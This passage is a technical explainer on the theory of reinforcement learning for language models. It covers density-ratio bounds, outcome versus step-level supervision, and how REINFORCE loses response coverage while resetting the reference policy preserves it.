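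*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao et al., 2025) measured the ratio of a whole response's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the previous one, while training Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. Over 217,454 responses, the logarithm of this ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.03 times the square root of the response's length in tokens. For 10,000 tokens the standard deviation is 3, so a typical response becomes more or less likely by a factor of about 20.

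The spread grows only with the square root of the length because increases in some tokens' probabilities partly offset decreases in others'. The same growth rate doesn't apply to the ratio in the bound, which concerns the comparator's own responses. Their average log ratio is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences at each token, which are never negative, so it grows in proportion to the length if the divergence per token is steady. The measurements also compare versions of the learner one update apart, while the comparator may be much further from the learner.

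### The summarization results

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL by training Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. GPT-4 compared 600 of the summaries with human-written ones. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for PPO, the standard method at the time, and 28.2 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning. With 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1 per cent and a published PPO result 77.6 per cent, a smaller difference than the variation between REBEL's runs.

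These results measure the algorithm's performance but don't test the bound, because both responses in each pair came from the learner and the researchers didn't estimate a density ratio to any comparator. They plotted the largest model's regression error during training and called it relatively low, given that most rewards lay between −10 and 10.

In their experiments, the trained 2.8-billion-parameter model had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 29.0 from its starting point. If we take the trained model as the comparator, C₂ in the first round was at least e²⁹, or about 4 × 10¹², because μ was then the starting model and C₂ is always at least the exponential of the divergence. Training raised the average score from the reward model by 2.8. For √(C₂ε) to be smaller than this gain, the root-mean-square regression error would have to be below 0.0000015. We would not expect a neural network to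 fit rewards that accurately, yet training succeeded. The divergence is uncertain, because the listed settings generate text at a temperature of 0.1, which favours a model's most likely words, but it would have to be far smaller for the bound to be useful.

### Choosing a better comparator

The bound holds for every comparator at once, so we can pick the one that makes it smallest. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely correct responses with a total probability of 0.2 under μ, so each has a probability of 0.0002. A comparator that always gives the same correct response has a ratio of 1/0.0002 = 5,000. A comparator that is μ restricted to correct responses gives each one with probability 0.001, so its ratio is 0.001/0.0002 = 5.

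Both comparators are always correct, so a learner that nearly matches either is nearly optimal. To keep √(Cε) below 0.1, ε has to be below 0.000002 for the first comparator but only below 0.002 for the second. No comparator that is always correct can have a ratio below 5, because it puts all its probability on correct responses, which have a total probability of only 0.2 under μ.

This calculation doesn't depend on response length. For a 500-token response, a ratio of 5 corresponds to an average factor of only 1.003 per token. The enormous ratios arise when the comparator puts most of its probability on a particular wording or style that μ seldom produces. When rewards are graded instead of right or wrong, a natural comparator draws N responses from μ and returns the best one. It gives no response more than N times its probability under μ, so its ratio is at most N.

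Hard prompts are a bigger obstacle. Suppose μ has a one-in-five chance of answering correctly on 99 per cent of prompts, but only a 1-in-100,000 chance on the rest. The restricted comparator's worst-case ratio is then 100,000. C₂ is the average, over prompts, of the reciprocal of the chance of a correct response, which Huang and colleagues call response coverage. In this example it is about 1,005. A third comparator could copy μ on the hard prompts and give correct responses on the others. It loses at most 0.01 of the reward and has a worst-case ratio of 5. If ε is 0.0001, its error term is 0.022, and adding the lost 0.01 gives 0.032. Using C₂ for the comparator that is always correct gives 0.32.

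These calculations assume a fixed μ. If μ is the learner itself, as in the summarization runs, every policy during training must continue to cover the comparator, and the proof assumes this without showing it.

### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for steps

Treating a response as a single action ignores its intermediate steps. For a long solution, a developer can pay for a grade on every step (process supervision) or only on the final result (outcome supervision). Outcome grades are cheaper, but they seem to require density ratios over whole trajectories, because each grade applies to a complete trajectory.

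Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that ratios for single states and actions are enough. Their dataset contains n paths of H steps, each labelled only with its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. They fit a reward for each step by requiring the fitted rewards along a path to add up to the recorded total, as nearly as possible in squared error. For any policy, the return predicted by this fit is wrong by at most about

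H^(3/2) √(C_sa log(|ℛ|/δ) / n),

where C_sa is that policy's worst-case ratio for a state and action at any step, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. In the earlier example of ten random choices between two actions, C_sa is 2 while the ratio for whole paths is 1,024.

The result is surprising because errors at different steps could cancel in the data but not under another policy. The Markov property limits this, because the next step from a state doesn't depend on how the learner arrived. Suppose many paths lead into a state and many lead out. If the errors on the way in varied between +1 and −1, the errors on the way out could not consistently offset them, and some trajectories would have a large total error. The errors can always cancel only if they are nearly constant on each side, such as +1 on every way in and −1 on every way out,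 and then they cancel for any policy that passes through the state. States where the errors are not nearly constant on each side must be rare in the data, and another policy visits them at most C_sa times as often.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* determines more exactly how much more data is needed when only outcome rewards are available, and puts the increase at one extra factor of H. If each step's reward is at most 1, about H⁴C_sa/ε² paths are enough for a suboptimality of ε, where C_sa now refers only to the comparator. In some problems with deterministic transitions and C_sa at most 2, any method needs on the order of H⁴/ε² paths.

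For text, state-action density ratios can be as large as whole-response ratios. If the state is the full text so far, different openings never lead to the same state. The last state and token together identify the entire response, so their ratio is the whole-response ratio. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and point to robotics as a setting where different paths do reach the same state. For text, their bound is weaker than a direct bound based on whole responses because it has the same ratio and an extra factor of H^(3/2), about 11,000 for 500 tokens. A good choice of comparator still helps, but only if the algorithm is pessimistic. Otherwise the guarantee needs all-policy coverage.

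The theorem also requires the total reward to be a sum over steps. The reward for a proof is a product, because a proof is correct only if every step is correct. For such rewards, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that a learner may need on the order of 2^H paths even when C_sa is a small constant. To see why, suppose one of two actions is right at each step and the data come from random choices. With 30 steps, about one path in a billion earns a reward, and the others are labelled zero. Letting the state record whether every step so far was right would turn the product into a sum, but it would also raise C_sa to 2³⁰, because the comparator always reaches the last step without a mistake and the paths in the data almost never do.

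When per-step grades are available, advantages are a safe choice. By the performance difference lemma, maximizing the sum of any fixed policy's advantages is the same as maximizing the return. Action values don't have this property, because they count the same future reward again at every step. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while another earns nothing immediately and 0.6 at the next step. The action values along the two paths add up to 1 and 1.2, so maximizing their sum selects the path with the lower return.

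Jia and colleagues show that if the fitted advantages have a mean squared error of ε under a distribution ν, a policy that maximizes them exactly has a suboptimality of at most 2H√(Cε), where C is the largest density ratio between any policy's distribution and ν. The factor of 2 arises because the fitted advantages may be too low for the comparator and too high for the policy that the learner chooses. When the bound is applied to text token by token, C is astronomically large because the possible policies include one that always writes the response ν covers worst.

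## Policy gradient from a good base model: a ratio that worsens during training

The density ratio between the comparator and the learner changes whenever the learner does. When a language model trains on its own responses, the ratio can therefore start small and become large, even if the model's reward rises at every step and its gradients are exact. Huang and colleagues prove this for a problem where the starting model gives the best response one time in six. They also show that a change to the training objective prevents this increase in the ratio.

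### The two-state plateau

The same effect occurs in the two-state machine, with states in place of responses. As the first section described, plain gradient ascent on this machine reduces the learner's share of time at j from a fifth to about 10⁻⁷. Under the long-run average reward that Kakade and Langford use, always staying at i earns 1 and always staying at j earns 2, so the comparator is always at j. The density ratio at j therefore rises from 5 to about ten million.

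The cause is visible in the gradient. If each state and action has its own parameter θ(s, a), and action probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), then

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1−γ) · d^π(s) π(a|s) A^π(s, a).

(For long-run averages, the factor 1/(1−γ) disappears.) The parameters at j change at a speed proportional to the time the learner spends there, so learning at j slows as the learner stays more at i.

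Crossing from i raises the long-run average reward only if the learner stays at j with a probability above 2/3, because each round trip includes two crossings that earn no reward. Until the learner reaches that probability, the gradient at i makes it less likely to cross to j. Kakade and Langford plot the resulting plateau, using exact gradients, on a time axis marked in units of 10⁷. A learner that estimated the gradients from experience would go about ten million steps between visits to j on the worst part of the plateau.

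### A small gradient and a poor policy

The performance difference lemma contains the same advantages as the gradient, but weights them by the comparator's states and actions. Multiplying and dividing by the learner's probabilities gives, for this kind of policy,

suboptimality = Σ_{s,a} w(s, a) · ∂V/∂θ(s, a),

where w(s, a) is the density ratio for states and actions. On the plateau, the sum has a single term because the comparator only ever stays at j. Suppose the learner stays there half the time. The ratio is then 1/(10⁻⁷ × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁷ and the derivative is 5 × 10⁻⁸. Their product is 1, which is exactly the difference between the comparator's reward and the learner's.

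If there are S states and the comparator takes one action in each, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the sum into

suboptimality ≤ √S · (max w) · ‖∇V‖,

where ‖∇V‖ is the length of the gradient. Convergence proofs for plain policy gradient rely on inequalities of this form. They first show that the gradient becomes small, which is a standard result for gradient ascent on a smooth function, and then conclude that the policy must be good. The conclusion doesn't follow if the ratio has grown in the meantime.

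Agarwal and colleagues prove a version for learners that adjust the action probabilities directly. The factor π(a|s) then drops out of the gradient, so the bound needs only the ratio for states, and the gradient term is the same quantity that has to be small before conservative policy iteration stops. If D is the worst-case ratio of d* to the restart distribution and A the number of actions, their limit on the number of updates is

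64γSA · D² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²).

If half of all episodes on the machine start at j and rewards are scaled to at most 1, this bound is 75 billion updates for a suboptimality of 0.1. The ratio-free bound for natural policy gradient is 2,000 updates.

They also prove that the gradient can be tiny far from the optimum. Their example is a chain with four actions in each state, where the learner takes the right action with probability below 1/4. With H = 600 intermediate states, the gradient's norm is below 10⁻⁷¹ and the suboptimality is at least 75. On longer chains, the second and higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help. Exploration algorithms solve such chains efficiently, so the difficulty is specific to methods that follow the gradient.

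With softmax parameters, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent eventually reaches an optimal policy if episodes can start in every state. They conjectured that this could take exponentially long, and Gen Li and colleagues proved it in 2021. Agarwal and colleagues get a reasonable rate by adding a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. When the gradient of the penalized objective is small enough, every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least 1/(2A), where A is the number of actions. This minimum keeps the ratio small when there are four actions, but it is too low to help when the actions are 10²⁴⁹ possible responses.

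A small ratio doesn't guarantee that policy gradient finds a good policy if the policy class is too restricted. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with a left state that costs 1 per step and a right state that costs nothing. Moving between them costs 2. The learner must go right with the same probability θ in both states. When θ is near zero, a rare move to the right costs 2 and is almost always followed by a move back that costs another 2, so gradient descent lowers θ to zero and stays there. The class contains the optimal policy, θ = 1, but not the intermediate improvement of staying on the right without yet moving there from the left. Bhandari and Russo prove that, under some regularity conditions, no such suboptimal stationary points exist if the class contains the improved policy for each of its members and the starting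 states cover those an optimal policy visits.

### Response coverage

For language models, Huang and colleagues again treat a whole response as one action. They measure a policy by its *response coverage*, the second-moment ratio described earlier:

C_π = E_x[1/p(x)],

where p(x) is the probability that the policy gives an optimal response to prompt x. This is the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce one, so lower numbers are better.

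A user can use good coverage without any training by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. The chance that none of them is optimal is at most C_π/N. With one prompt and p = 1/6, the chance that 26 draws include an optimal response is 99 per cent.

Training should do about as well, and Huang and colleagues turn this into a definition. An algorithm is *coverage-preserving* if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows at most polynomially with the base model's response coverage C_base, 1/ε, the complexity of the policy class, and the logarithm of one over the failure probability. They prove that REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method on which PPO builds, isn't coverage-preserving.

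### How coverage collapses

Their counterexample has one prompt and a target suboptimality ε of at most 1/64:

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total, shared equally |

C_base is 6. Each response has its own parameter, and an exact gradient step of size α changes the parameter of response y by

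α π(y) (r(y) − J),

where J is the current average reward. With ε = 0.001, J starts at 0.499. In units of α, the first step raises the runner-up's parameter by 0.166 and the best response's by 0.084, and lowers each of the others by 0.00025. The two good responses have almost the same advantage, but the runner-up is twice as likely and so gains twice as much.

To see where this leads, ignore the small reward gap and the slow decline of the zero-reward parameters, and let the steps be very small. Write W₁ and W₂ for the exponentials of the first two parameters, scaled to start at 1/6 and 1/3, so that the other responses have a fixed total weight of 1/2. Each W then grows at a speed proportional to its own square, which makes 1/W₁ and 1/W₂ fall equally fast. Their difference stays at 6 − 3 = 3. So W₁ can never exceed 1/3, while W₂ grows without limit:

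| W₂ | W₁ | Chance of the best response | Chance of the runner-up | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.030 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The reward rises because the runner-up takes probability from the zero-reward responses, but it also takes probability from the best response. The construction needs many zero-reward responses for the best response to lose probability. If there were only one, with a probability of 1/2, policy gradient would quickly lower its parameter, which would free probability for both good responses.

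The reward gap of 3ε eventually favours the best response, but only after a long delay. The runner-up's parameter rises as long as its reward is above average, and the remaining probability on zero-reward responses holds the average down. Once the runner-up dominates, the best response gains on it only if the best response is at least about 1/(6ε) times as likely as all the zero-reward responses together. For ε = 0.001 the required ratio is about 167, but the actual ratio starts at 1/3. It climbs slowly while the probabilities of the best response and the zero-reward responses both shrink.

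Huang and colleagues prove that the response coverage reaches at least e^{1/(4√ε)}/7 before the learner settles within ε of the optimum. Recovery is then slow because the gradient for the best response is proportional to its probability. For any α up to 1/5, the number of steps is at least

e^{1/(4√ε)} / (630α√ε).

This holds with or without a penalty for leaving the base model. Without the penalty they prove a much larger bound, 2e^{1/(16ε)}/(315α). With α = 0.2 the bounds are:

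| ε | Steps with a penalty | Steps without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁷⁰ |

The theorem's lower bound on the number of steps is therefore vacuous at ε = 0.01 but enormous at ε = 0.0001. On the plateau, the learner nearly always gives the second-best response, so its suboptimality is only about 3ε, and the enormous number of steps is needed to remove 2ε of that. The theorem rules out a polynomial guarantee, but it doesn't show that REINFORCE gets stuck at a low reward.

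### Why a penalty for leaving the base model is too weak

Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward, so the learner maximizes

J(π) − (1/η) · KL(π‖base).

A small η means a strong penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to base(y)·e^{ηr(y)}. In the counterexample, this makes the odds of the best response against the runner-up ½e^{3εη}. A policy within ε of the optimum needs odds of at least 2, so η must be at least log 4/(3ε), which is about 462 for ε = 0.001.

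At that strength the penalty hardly discourages collapse. A learner that always gives the runner-up has a divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.1 from the base model, so the penalty subtracts only 1.1/462 = 0.0024 from its objective, while switching from the base model to the runner-up raises its reward by 0.498. The divergence is an average over the learner's own responses, so a response the learner has stopped giving adds almost nothing to it. The penalty does eventually raise the best response's probability again, which is why the bound with the penalty is so much lower than the bound without it, but only once that probability has become exponentially small.

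A strong penalty would protect the best response but prevent most of the learning. With η = 1, the ideal policy has an average reward of only 0.73.

### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues keep the strong penalty but move the policy it refers to. Their scheme, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, starts from the base model and repeats two steps:

1. Make the latest policy, π_t, the new reference.
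2. Train π_{t+1} to approximately maximize J(π) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t).

The ideal result of a round is proportional to π_t(y)·e^{ηr(y)}, which is the multiplicative update of natural policy gradient with the reward in place of the advantage. After t ideal rounds, the policy is proportional to base(y)·e^{tηr(y)}, so t rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty t times weaker. In the counterexample with η = 1, ten ideal rounds raise the reward to 0.998 and the probability of the best response from 0.17 to 0.34. In general, ideal rounds never lower the probability of an optimal response, and the suboptimality after t of them is at most (log C_base)/(ηt).

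For text, the learner can only approximate the ideal update by gradient steps, which brings back the gradient inequality. But the comparator within a round is now that round's ideal policy instead of an optimal one, and this target is close to where the learner starts. Huang and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall on the penalized objective is at most

½ · max(target/learner) · (gradient · remaining change in the parameters).

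The analysis covers a version of PPO that draws one batch of responses from π_t and takes many gradient steps on it. The policies are log-linear, and the reward is linear in the same features. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector, so that no reward exceeds B. With η = 1/B, the target's probability for any response is at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times the learner's throughout the round. In the counterexample, the corresponding ratio for an optimal comparator can exceed 10¹⁰.

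### How approximation errors accumulate

Small errors in each round could still wear the coverage away. The proof tracks the square root of p, the probability of an optimal response. An ideal round cannot lower it, and an approximate round whose result has a divergence of KL_t from the ideal one lowers it by at most √KL_t. So

√p_T ≥ √p_base − Σ_t √KL_t.

Suppose p_base is 1/6 and training takes 249 rounds. Then p stays above half its original value if √p falls by less than 0.12 in total, or 0.00048 per round, so a divergence of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per round is acceptable.

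The general theorem is stricter because it also guarantees the final reward and allows for many prompts. If every round's divergence is at most

1 / (64 C_base T² log(eT)),

then the suboptimality after T rounds is at most log(2C_base)/(ηT). For C_base = 6, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, this means 249 rounds with a divergence of at most 6 × 10⁻⁹ each. The theorem also guarantees that most prompts keep at least half their original chance of an optimal response throughout training. "Most" is about 80 per cent of prompts in this example, and the share rises only slowly with T. The bound on the final reward has no such exception.

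### REBEL and other algorithms

When REBEL samples both responses from the learner, its original bound assumes that the learner maintains its coverage throughout training. Huang and colleagues prove this for the same log-linear policies. REBEL measures changes in log-probability relative to the latest policy, so it resets the reference every round without a separate rule.

Its regression also suits the argument well. The squared error on pairs is exactly twice the mean squared error of the centred log-probability changes, and for log-linear policies it is a convex quadratic function of the parameters with the ideal update as a minimum. Gradient descent on it therefore has no plateaus of the kind that slow REINFORCE. The total cost has the same form as for the PPO variant. The table leaves out logarithms and powers of B, and d is the number of features:

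| Algorithm with resets | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | C_base/ε³ | d · C_base/ε³ |
| REBEL, both responses from the learner | C_base/ε³ | C_base/ε³ |
| Kimi-style, average reward as baseline | C_base^{5/4}/ε^{7/2} | d · C_base^{5/4}/ε^{7/2} |
| Kimi-style, estimated exact baseline | C_base/ε³ | d · C_base^{3/2}/ε⁴ |

The average reward is a biased baseline, so the third algorithm needs smaller updates and more rounds. The fourth removes most of the bias by drawing about 1/ε extra responses per prompt.

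Some pairwise methods, such as online direct preference optimization, draw fresh responses from the learner but keep the base model in the log-probability ratio. Their ideal solution is the same as with a fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues expect these methods to be prone to the same collapse, but their theorem covers only REINFORCE.

They also distinguish clipping from the penalty. Clipping reduces the number of samples needed when the ratios of new to old probabilities become large, but it doesn't by itself keep the learner near its reference. They recommend the narrowest clipping range that leaves the ideal update unclipped, from e^{−2ηR} to e^{2ηR}, where R is the largest reward. A stronger penalty (smaller η) therefore calls for tighter clipping. With η = 1/R the range is 0.14 to 7.4, while with η = 0.1/R it is 0.82 to 1.22, close to the limits of 0.8 and 1.2 common in practice.

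These bounds show that resets are faster when ε is small enough, because an exponential eventually exceeds any power, but they don't show this at every accuracy. At ε = 0.001, 1/ε³ is a billion, while the lower bound for REINFORCE with a penalty is only 680 steps.

### The experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a modified version of the counterexample, using exact gradients. The modified version has one prompt, a best response with reward 1, a runner-up with reward 0.8 and 100 responses with reward 0. The base model gives the best response with probability 1/16 and the runner-up with probability 1/3. They widened the reward gap and lowered the best response's starting probability to make the collapse and the plateau easier to see.

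Both methods took 10,000 steps with α = 1. REINFORCE used the strongest fixed penalty that would still allow a suboptimality of 0.009 (η ≈ 23.6). The method with resets used η ≈ 0.78 and, in the main run, changed its reference every 100 steps.

| Method | Steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a fixed penalty | 7,364 |
| Resets every 100 steps | 2,911 |
| Resets every 10 steps | 520 |

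The fixed penalty produced the predicted plateau near the runner-up's reward, while resets kept improving the coverage. Resets were faster by a factor of 2.5 in the main run and 14 with the best of the five reset intervals tested. These gains are useful but far from exponential, even though the problem was designed to show the effect. The step size was the largest of three candidates and the fastest in tests at both penalty strengths, so an even larger one might have changed the comparison. It was also five times the theorem's limit.

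The paper includes no experiments on language models, and outside evidence is mixed. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, resets the reference periodically because its developers found that a penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the objective and slow learning. DeepSeek-R1's training also used periodic resets. But DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero trained successful reasoning models with no such penalty. The theory also requires an accurate solution in each round, whereas common practice is to take only one to four gradient steps.

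### What the theory leaves out

The full guarantees, which bound both gradient steps and samples, apply to log-linear policies over fixed features, meaning models whose internal representation no longer changes during training. For general policies with clipping, Huang and colleagues bound only the number of samples. They also assume that a separate procedure solves each round's optimization problem and that the policy class contains every round's ideal policy.

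Efficient training requires both good response coverage and features that generalize. The resources needed for training scale with B³ or a slightly higher power, and B can be large. If every response had its own feature and a million responses earned a reward of 1, the reward's weight vector would have a length of 1,000, and B³ would be a billion.

The theory also treats each response as a single action. Huang and colleagues leave open how token-level structure and the large density ratios of long responses affect the result, and whether it extends to agents that interact over many rounds.

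The guarantees weaken on prompts that the base model can hardly solve. In the earlier example, where one prompt in a hundred was very hard, C_base is about 1,005 instead of 5, and the bounds on the resources needed for training rise at least in proportion. An extension of the theorem allows any comparator, with an accuracy requirement that depends on how well the base model covers that comparator. Using a comparator that copies the base model on the hard prompts can avoid most of this increase, but the theorem then no longer guarantees any improvement on those prompts.
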